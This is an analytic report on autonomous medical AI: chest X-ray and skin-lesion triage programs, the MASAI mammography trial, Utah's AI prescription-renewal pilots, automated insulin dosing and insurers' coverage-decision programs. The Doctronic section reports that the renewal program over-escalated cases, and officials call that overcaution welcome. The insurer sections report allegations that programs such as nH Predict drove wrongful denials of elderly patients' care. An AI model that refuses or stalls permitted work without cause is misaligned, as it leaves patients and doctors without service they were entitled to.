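Oxipit's program ChestLink reports a chest X-ray by itself only if it classifies the image as normal. A radiologist reads all the others. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that this appeals in Britain because the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

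Developers of such programs set the threshold so that an abnormal image is almost never classified as normal. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99%, though they don't attribute these figures to ChestLink. As a result of this threshold, specificity was only 28–67%. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, 1% to 20% of preventive chest X-rays show disease. If 100 of 1,000 images are abnormal, a program with 99% sensitivity misses one of them and reports 252 to 603 of the 900 normal images as normal, leaving roughly 400 to 750 images for radiologists to read.

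Oxipit has a class IIb CE mark for this use, which allows it to sell the program in the European Union. Class IIb is the second-highest risk class for medical devices. Autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off every report.

The law also defines a report as a clinical evaluation, which takes account of why the doctor asked for the X-ray. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. A program given only the image could interpret it correctly and still falsely reassure the patient.

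### DERM and the discharged skin lesion

In England, family doctors send patients with suspicious moles and other marks to an urgent skin cancer service, but only about 6% of these patients have cancer. DERM, a program made by Skin Analytics, sorts the referrals. A trained member of staff photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies the lesion as one of several types. If more than one type is possible, DERM chooses the most dangerous. A dermatologist reviews every case that the program labels as cancer or pre-cancer. Patients with a benign result leave the urgent service, with advice to watch the lesion and come back if it changes.

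About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM, for example because they are under a nail, on the sole of the foot or hidden by hair. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, reviews the accuracy studies for the rest in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). In one study, DERM found 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs found 97.0%. In another, DERM found 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patients in person found 93.8%, but DERM correctly cleared only 45.0% of harmless lesions, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists.

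NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, commissioned by the government, covers four NHS sites where dermatologists reviewed the cases that DERM proposed to discharge. They overturned 36% of the proposed discharges, or 754 cases. Those cases included seven cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. The 36% figure implies about 2,100 proposed discharges, so the review found about one cancer for every 300 of them. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of the 754 patients.

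According to one estimate in the NICE guidance, a second reading would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Among 1,000 urgent referrals with 60 cancers, it would reduce the number missed from three to about one. Whether this justifies the dermatologists' time depends on which cancers the second reading catches, since a missed melanoma can kill, while most basal cell carcinomas grow slowly.

Missed cancers are also hard to count, because patients whom DERM discharges usually have no biopsy. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) report on 14,500 cases at two hospitals, with confirmed outcomes for 8,571 lesions. In a *Response* to critics, they partly accept that missing outcomes could bias the results, but deny that this does much harm to their conclusions. Skin Analytics' own monitoring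 of DERM, reported in *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, found 97% sensitivity for melanoma among 1,889 cases up to November 2025, which would mean the program missed about 57 melanomas.

DERM has a class III CE mark, the highest risk class. NICE recommends it for three years from May 2025 on condition that the company collects more evidence, and left the recommendation unchanged after a review in March 2026. A health professional must also review the results of patients with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to obtain consent, consider a second reading at first, and move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they use the program. On 6 October 2026, Skin Analytics announced a rollout across south-east England in *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks*, and called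 it the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history.

### MASAI and the number of radiologists

In the Swedish MASAI trial, a program determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but the radiologists made the diagnosis. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the program's findings, which might help them notice a cancer or might encourage them to rely on the program.

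*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, in which investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. As a direct measure of what screening missed, they counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

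| | With the program | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so they could conclude that the new system was no worse by that standard. The trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers, because the data also fit an 18% increase. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

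MASAI provides much stronger evidence than the simulations on old English mammograms in the previous section, because radiologists worked with the program and the investigators followed the women afterwards. But the program both decided how many radiologists read each mammogram and helped them search it, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that a mammogram with a low score needs no reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which analyses past mammograms, reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 12.9% would have gone to a single radiologist, or to none if the program had cleared low scores by itself. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5%, so a hospital that updates the program also changes which women get two readers.

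Transpara has a CE mark and FDA clearance. Gommers and colleagues say that health services may consider this form of screening for clinical practice.

### Narrow tasks and repeat tests

The eye test suggests that autonomy is generally safest where the task is narrow and another scheduled test follows a negative result. The four systems differ in both respects.

| | What the program settles alone | Specialist who sees a negative case | Next scheduled test |
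|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Whether to refer the patient | None | In a year |
| ChestLink | Whether the X-ray is normal | None | None |
| DERM in autonomous use | Whether the patient leaves the urgent service | None | None |
| Transpara in MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read the image | At least one radiologist | At the next screening round |

A program is easier to test when its task is narrow. "More than mild" retinopathy has an agreed definition, so researchers can count the cases a program misses. ChestLink's task is broader than it looks, because calling a chest X-ray normal means ruling out every abnormality that could appear on one. Nash and colleagues also note that radiologists have no standard definition of "normal".

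Narrow programs also miss conditions they were not built to detect. In the 2018 trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. LumineticsCore did not flag six of them, though an eye doctor might have noticed the problem. DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion, so a patient with a painful inflammatory condition may move from the urgent queue to the routine one without the diagnosis a dermatologist could have given at the first appointment.

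The value of a repeat test depends on how fast the disease develops and whether the patient returns. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for a yearly test to be useful. A melanoma may progress too quickly for that, and a patient whom DERM has discharged has to notice any change without help. Programs with no repeat test therefore need a higher sensitivity. Two independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 87.2%, would together find about 98% of cases, which is roughly what NICE's figures suggest for DERM with a second reader. However, some of the patients found by repeat testing would get their diagnosis a year late.

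The argument therefore holds for LumineticsCore only to the extent that patients come back. If the tests are again assumed to be independent, increasing the share of patients who return from half to 90% would raise the number of missed cases found by the second test from fewer than six of the 13 to about ten. The manufacturer would have to raise the sensitivity of a single test from 87% to nearly 92% to find as many additional cases.

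## Prescribing and dosing

A prescribing program decides whether a patient gets a drug, and months may pass before anyone checks the effect. Utah is letting companies test such programs, and in its oldest pilot a doctor still approves every prescription. Automated insulin pumps have far more autonomy. They adjust the dose of a potentially lethal drug every five minutes without anyone approving each dose.

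### A renewal at Doctronic

Doctronic is a telehealth company whose AI agent renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. For example, a woman who has run out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and has no refills left could use it to renew her prescription. The terms of the pilot are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

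1. She creates an account. The program discloses that it is an AI, how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the state. An outside service verifies her identity.
2. She photographs the pharmacy label or the pill bottle. The program reads the drug, the dose and the name, and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, the request ends there, and she gets an email address for technical support.
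3. The program queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records from across the country. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a doctor.
4. The program asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and checks her other medicines for interactions.
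5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either authorises a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. She can also ask for a doctor at any point.
6. The pharmacist receives a renewal marked as AI-generated and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The program may renew only the drugs on a list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances and injections. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

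### 250 patients, or 250 per class?

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

From phase 2 onwards, the patient may already have taken the first tablets when a doctor finds a mistake.

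The signed agreement sets the doctor-review phase at 250 patients in total, without dividing them by medication class. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published in Becker's Hospital Review and relying on Politico, instead reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class. The agreement's figure is the right one because the agreement binds the company.

The drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 patients per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews. A total of 250 patients would average about 28 per class, and probably fewer in a small class such as drugs that prevent blood clots.

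Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* incorrectly reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase 2. The agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the program, but it sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. State officials have to judge whether the results are good enough.

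### Was a doctor involved?

A doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, as state officials confirmed in April 2026. The agreement eventually allows renewals without a doctor, and some reports described the program as if it already worked that way. Becker's Hospital Review said it worked "without physician involvement", although the same article mentioned the 250 reviews. In July 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) still reported that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor.

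Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months into the pilot. The latest account, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, also describes doctors approving every renewal. It is second-hand but consistent with the earlier statements, and it gives no results beyond those the state published in May.

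### The five-month results

The published results cover the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The program escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For 250 requests, these percentages give the following numbers.

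| | Doctor saw no obstacle to renewal | Doctor saw reason for caution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program recommended renewal | 164 | 16 | 180 |
| Program escalated | 22 | 48 | 70 |
| Total | 186 | 64 | 250 |

Doctors saw reason for caution in 64 cases, and the program escalated only 48 of them. If the doctors were right, its sensitivity to cases that needed a closer look was 75%, which looks less reassuring than the 91% agreement.

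A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. By that measure, only about five of the 180 renewals remain doubtful, and sensitivity rises to about 90%. But the second review could only improve the program's score, because it left out the renewals that the first doctor had accepted.

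In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reports that doctors agree with the program as often as they agree with each other. Agreement between doctors would be a fair standard, since they differ about borderline cases. Testing the program properly against that standard requires two doctors to judge the same cases independently, including the easy ones.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each renewal on the information the program had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new illness, the doctor might not know about it. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

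Overcautious escalations use up doctors' time, which has a cost, as in the lender example. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the program to approve more renewals. It would then approve without review some of the 22 cases it escalated unnecessarily, but probably also some of the 48 that doctors wanted to see. State officials call overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to their data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

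### What a clean record can prove

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its program and its doctors from none to "minor-to-moderate risk".

A short record without serious errors is weak evidence that such errors are rare. If each renewal has a probability p of a serious error, and the renewals are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n renewals is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

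(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Renewals without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 28 (the average for one drug class in phase 1) | 10% |
| 250 (phase 1) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if the program made no serious errors in either phase, that result would therefore be compatible with a rate of 240 serious errors per 100,000 renewals. If the true rate were one in 2,000, the program would have a 54% chance of completing all 1,250 cases without one. If the program escalates 28% of requests, the 250 patients in Phase 1, with one request each, yield only 180 recommended renewals, and the upper bound on the serious error rate rises to 1.7%.

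The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, the bounds double. The calculation also assumes that later patients and versions of the program resemble those in the sample. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

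In phase 3, doctors will never review most errors. If a month's renewals include two serious errors and doctors sample 5% of the renewals at random, the sample has about a 10% chance of containing at least one of them.

Agreement with a doctor also doesn't show that patients benefit, because the program and the doctor may both renew a drug that has stopped working. Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which its AI matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that study also measured agreement, and on a different task. Evidence of benefit would have to show, for example, that patients with access to the program miss fewer doses, have better-controlled blood pressure or go to hospital less often than similar patients without it. The state acknowledges that it has no robust evidence of this kind yet and has scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

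The possible benefit is large. The state estimates that patients' failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. A renewal program could reduce some of that difficulty, but it wouldn't help patients who have the tablets and don't take them.

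### What Utah waived

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if its program follows the agreed procedure for renewing prescriptions. The division also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the program handled. The waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year. Either the state's AI office or the company can end it at any time.

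It covers only state enforcement, so patients can still sue and federal law still applies. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Doctronic told reporters that it had malpractice insurance for the program. Yet its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The slides for the medical board list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements.

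### The medical board's objections

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this reassessment, they said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

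The American College of Physicians' *Joint letter to chair of Utah MLB regarding use of AI* adds that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse.

State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, the program must ask about the things the board listed, and a doctor was approving every renewal. The officials invited the board to review the data and future proposals, and have since set up a joint working group.

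The reply is convincing about phase 1 but less so about later phases, when the same doctors will review renewals only after they have gone out, and eventually will review only a sample. The board's case also has a weakness, because it compares the program with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get. The state's AI office points out that covering doctors often work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Nobody has published a comparison of the program's errors with the errors made in those queues.

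### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that the program doesn't consult a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A doctor's record also contains laboratory results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses and notes. If a doctor told the woman last month to stop taking lisinopril because her kidneys were failing, the pharmacy data might still show an active prescription.

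The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers three options. The state could require Doctronic to obtain the record or hold a free video appointment before any renewal. It could require Doctronic only to recommend one of these steps and note the reason if the patient declined. Or it could leave the rules alone. The office recommended the second option. It feared that a strict requirement would exclude the people who most need the service, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

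The office also argued that pharmacists, urgent-care clinics and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions without full records. It conceded that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and past records matter most in long-term illness.

Its other main argument is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would be most useful. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which gives metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. Metformin is on the list. The office also proposed new conditions for several listed drugs:

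- Doctronic should remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.
- Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, should answer questions about bleeding before each refill. Any worrying answer should go to a doctor. They should also see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.
- The program should never renew short courses of steroids by itself.
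- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a recent blood test on file.

These conditions bring back part of the strict option for the riskier drugs, which seems a sensible compromise. The slides for the board confirm the removal of one drug and tighter requirements on health records.

### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah's later agreements set numerical standards. Legion Health's program renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and may not handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to a briefing by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the program in more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine).

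If Legion's agreement counts disagreements the same way, Doctronic's 91% would fail this test, and so would the 97% it reached after a second review. Because the sample is small, a program with a true agreement rate of 97% would still have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first phase.

Nolla Health's program can write a patient's first prescription. An adult with mild or moderate acne photographs their face from five angles, and the program grades the acne and chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. It can't prescribe pills. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, defended the choice of acne as "comparatively low risk". But the program also has to identify the rash as acne, whereas with a renewal a doctor has already diagnosed the condition.

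Nolla's founder announced that the program can now make the prescribing decision itself. For now, two doctors approve every prescription. According to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, this first phase lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to advance, the program must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have sent to a doctor because the drug was unsuitable. In the last phase, doctors review at least 10% of cases.

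The rule on hard stops targets the errors that matter most, whereas an overall agreement rate counts trivial and dangerous differences equally. However, only patients with a hard stop test the rule. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the program catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of hard stops in the long run.

August AI, another company with a new agreement, will renew existing prescriptions as Doctronic does. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI starts with about 148 drugs, lower-risk ones first, and that the state has added clearer liability terms, better access to health records and outside evaluation. Critics had attacked the first pilot on these points.

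### Insulin every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and have to take it for life. Too little leads to dangerously high blood sugar, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. The right amount changes with meals, exercise, sleep and illness. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures blood sugar, a program sets the dose, and a pump delivers it.

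The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023 for people aged six and over, needs only the user's body weight to start. Engineers wrote its basic dosing rule, and the program then uses the sensor readings to adapt the doses to the user. Users announce each meal as usual size, larger or smaller, but don't count carbohydrates or set doses.

In a simplified version of the control loop's calculation, one unit of insulin lowers a man's blood sugar by 50 mg/dL, his target is 110 and the sensor reads 180. He needs (180 − 110) / 50 = 1.4 units. If 0.9 units from earlier doses have yet to act, the pump subtracts them and gives 0.5. Five minutes later the sensor reads 185, so he needs 1.5 units. About 1.35 are still to act, so the pump gives 0.15. Without the subtraction, the program would keep adding full doses before the first had taken effect.

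The loop runs 288 times a day, so doctors can't approve each dose and instead review the records at appointments weeks or months later. Small doses and frequent measurements protect the patient by letting the program reduce or stop the insulin when blood sugar falls. Doctronic's program has no such feedback. After it renews a drug for 90 days, it may receive no information about the drug's effect until the next request.

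*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) assigned 219 people to the iLet bionic pancreas and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Time spent at very low blood sugar, below 54 mg/dL, was about the same in both groups.

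Severe episodes of low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. The difference was not statistically significant, but these rates are based on only about ten episodes with the iLet and three with usual care. The trial gives good evidence that the iLet improves average blood sugar, but much weaker evidence about its most dangerous failures, because so few severe episodes occurred.

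Those failures often start outside the dosing program. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, the program in the example gives 1.2 units too many and lowers the man's blood sugar towards 50 mg/dL instead of 110. If the tube under his skin is blocked, the program counts insulin that never reached him. His blood sugar keeps rising, and within hours he may develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Blocked or dislodged tubes accounted for most of the adverse events reported with the iLet in the trial.

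Exercise and unannounced meals are hard for the program to handle because injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. The program can stop the pump when blood sugar drops, but it can't remove insulin already in the body. The user then has to eat sugar, so the system still depends on someone being awake to hear the alarm.

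## Health insurers' coverage decisions

Insurers in the United States now use programs to help decide what to cover, and a patient whose insurer won't pay can go without treatment. The best-documented cases come from Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than 30 million people get it through Medicare Advantage, in which private companies run the insurance. The government pays these companies a fixed sum for each member, so they keep more of the money when members use less care.

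### Before and during a nursing stay

Suppose an 82-year-old woman has had surgery for a broken hip, and her hospital doctor wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility for nursing care and physiotherapy. Before she moves, her insurer has to agree that the stay is medically necessary, a step called prior authorisation. The doctor sends a request online or by fax, and the insurer checks it against Medicare's coverage rules. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require prior authorisation for such stays, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

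Once the patient is in the facility, the insurer conducts length-of-stay reviews, periodically reconsidering whether she still needs to be there. If it decides she doesn't, it sends her a notice with the date payment will end. She can then appeal, pay the bill herself or leave.

In 2022, an average nursing stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, and 30 days of care at home cost about $1,907. These figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, based on internal documents from three large insurers. The difference gives insurers a strong reason to prefer care at home, although home is also the better place for some patients.

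### Programs that sort requests

A program can predict how much care a patient will need. It can also approve clear requests by itself and send doubtful ones to staff, who may deny them. The three insurers told the Senate subcommittee that their programs may approve requests but not deny them, and that a physician makes every final denial on medical grounds.

In 2021 UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, tested a program that separated procedures the company could approve automatically from those that staff had to examine. The program's criteria included how often the company already denied the procedure, the potential for fraud and waste, and the labour that automatic approval would save. In early tests, the program shortened reviews and increased denials. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that earlier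 reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the program. Outside doctors would have to re-examine the denied cases to determine whether the decisions had become better or worse.

A program that can only approve requests still affects how many an insurer denies, because staff can deny the requests that reach them but not those the program has already approved. If reviewers deny 30% of the requests they see, moving 100 requests from automatic approval to review adds about 30 denials. CVS, another of the three insurers, tested a version of its program built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. These approvals, which CVS called mistakes, were ten times as common for post-acute care (rehabilitation and nursing after a hospital stay) as for hospital admissions.

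UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its rate for all requests rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The company was automating parts of the process during those years, but it was also changing who managed the requests, and the pandemic temporarily altered some admission rules. The timing therefore doesn't show that a program caused the increase. Senate staff call the figures troubling whether programs or people were responsible.

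In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use these predictions to correct bad denials early, or to identify patients unlikely to appeal.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, makes a program called nH Predict. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate the patient's care needs and length of stay, according to Thubron, in *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*.

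Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in November 2023 and are asking to represent Medicare Advantage members across the country. They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians to cut off care, and that it knew the program was wrong 90% of the time.

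The lawsuit followed an investigation by the news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected. For a 20-day forecast, that is a margin of about five hours. If the report is right, staff had good reason to treat the forecast as an instruction, even if a physician signed each denial.

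UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and says its medical directors make them under Medicare's criteria. In CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a naviHealth spokesperson called the program a guide that helps the company tell providers what care a patient may need.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" decide claims. If the case reaches trial, the court may have to decide how much a physician must do before a decision counts as the physician's own.

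The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The order does not settle whether UnitedHealth uses the program to decide coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 10 August, calls the central allegation false. By then, nearly three years into the case, the lawyers had not questioned any fact witnesses under oath or argued over whether the case can proceed as a class action, so the 90% error rate remains an allegation.

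### Reversed appeals and wrong denials

The plaintiffs say that 90% of appealed denials were reversed. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives a higher rate, 95%, for requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests, and patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials. At these rates, 10,000 requests would lead to 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals.

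| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Denied | 1,200 |
| Denied and appealed | 216 |
| Reversed on appeal | 205 |
| Upheld on appeal | 11 |
| Denied and never appealed | 984 |

Nobody re-examined 984 of the denials, so a reversal rate of 95% is compatible with a wide range of error rates. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, about 17% of all the denials were wrong if all 984 were correct, and 99% were wrong if none of them were.

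Patients who appeal are not a random sample of those denied, since they may have stronger cases or relatives with time to fight, while the sickest patients may give up. A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have sent better records with the appeal. The plaintiffs themselves accuse UnitedHealth of granting late-stage appeals so that patients never exhaust the process, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025).

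The complaint's figures are even weaker evidence about denials as a whole. It gives an appeal rate of about 0.2%, so out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, and nobody would have checked the other 99,800. The inspector general's appeal rate is 90 times as high, but it covers refused admissions, whereas Lokken's insurer ended a stay that had already begun.

Investigators can avoid the problem by choosing the cases themselves. In an earlier study, the inspector general's office examined a sample of requests that insurers had denied in 2019 and found that the insurers should have approved 13% of them. The sample covered all kinds of care. The rate may be higher for post-acute care, which was among the areas most prone to wrongful denials.

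The inspector general found that naviHealth denied 14% of nursing-facility requests, compared with 11% where insurers processed requests themselves, and that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. These figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth's denial rates were highest for long-term acute care hospitals (73%) and inpatient rehabilitation facilities (68%), but the Minnesota court accepted evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either.

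### PxDx and the unopened file

A doctor can also sign a denial without examining the case. In March 2023, an investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for the news organisation ProPublica described PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. It reviews bills for care patients have already received, mostly tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars. An algorithm checks whether the billed test or procedure is on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes into a batch for a company doctor to reject.

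According to internal records, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each of those claims would take 5,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for more than 30 doctors. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

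Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. The dispute is about the claims whose codes don't match. A wrong code may be a clerical error, or the patient may have had an unusual reason for the test, and a doctor would need to open the file to find out.

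According to the investigation, PxDx applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data, although CBS News later wrote that the process used artificial intelligence. The weakness was in the review, and a machine-learning program with the same kind of sign-off would have the same weakness.

### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. That changed in six states on 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It will run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in Medicare's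 history.

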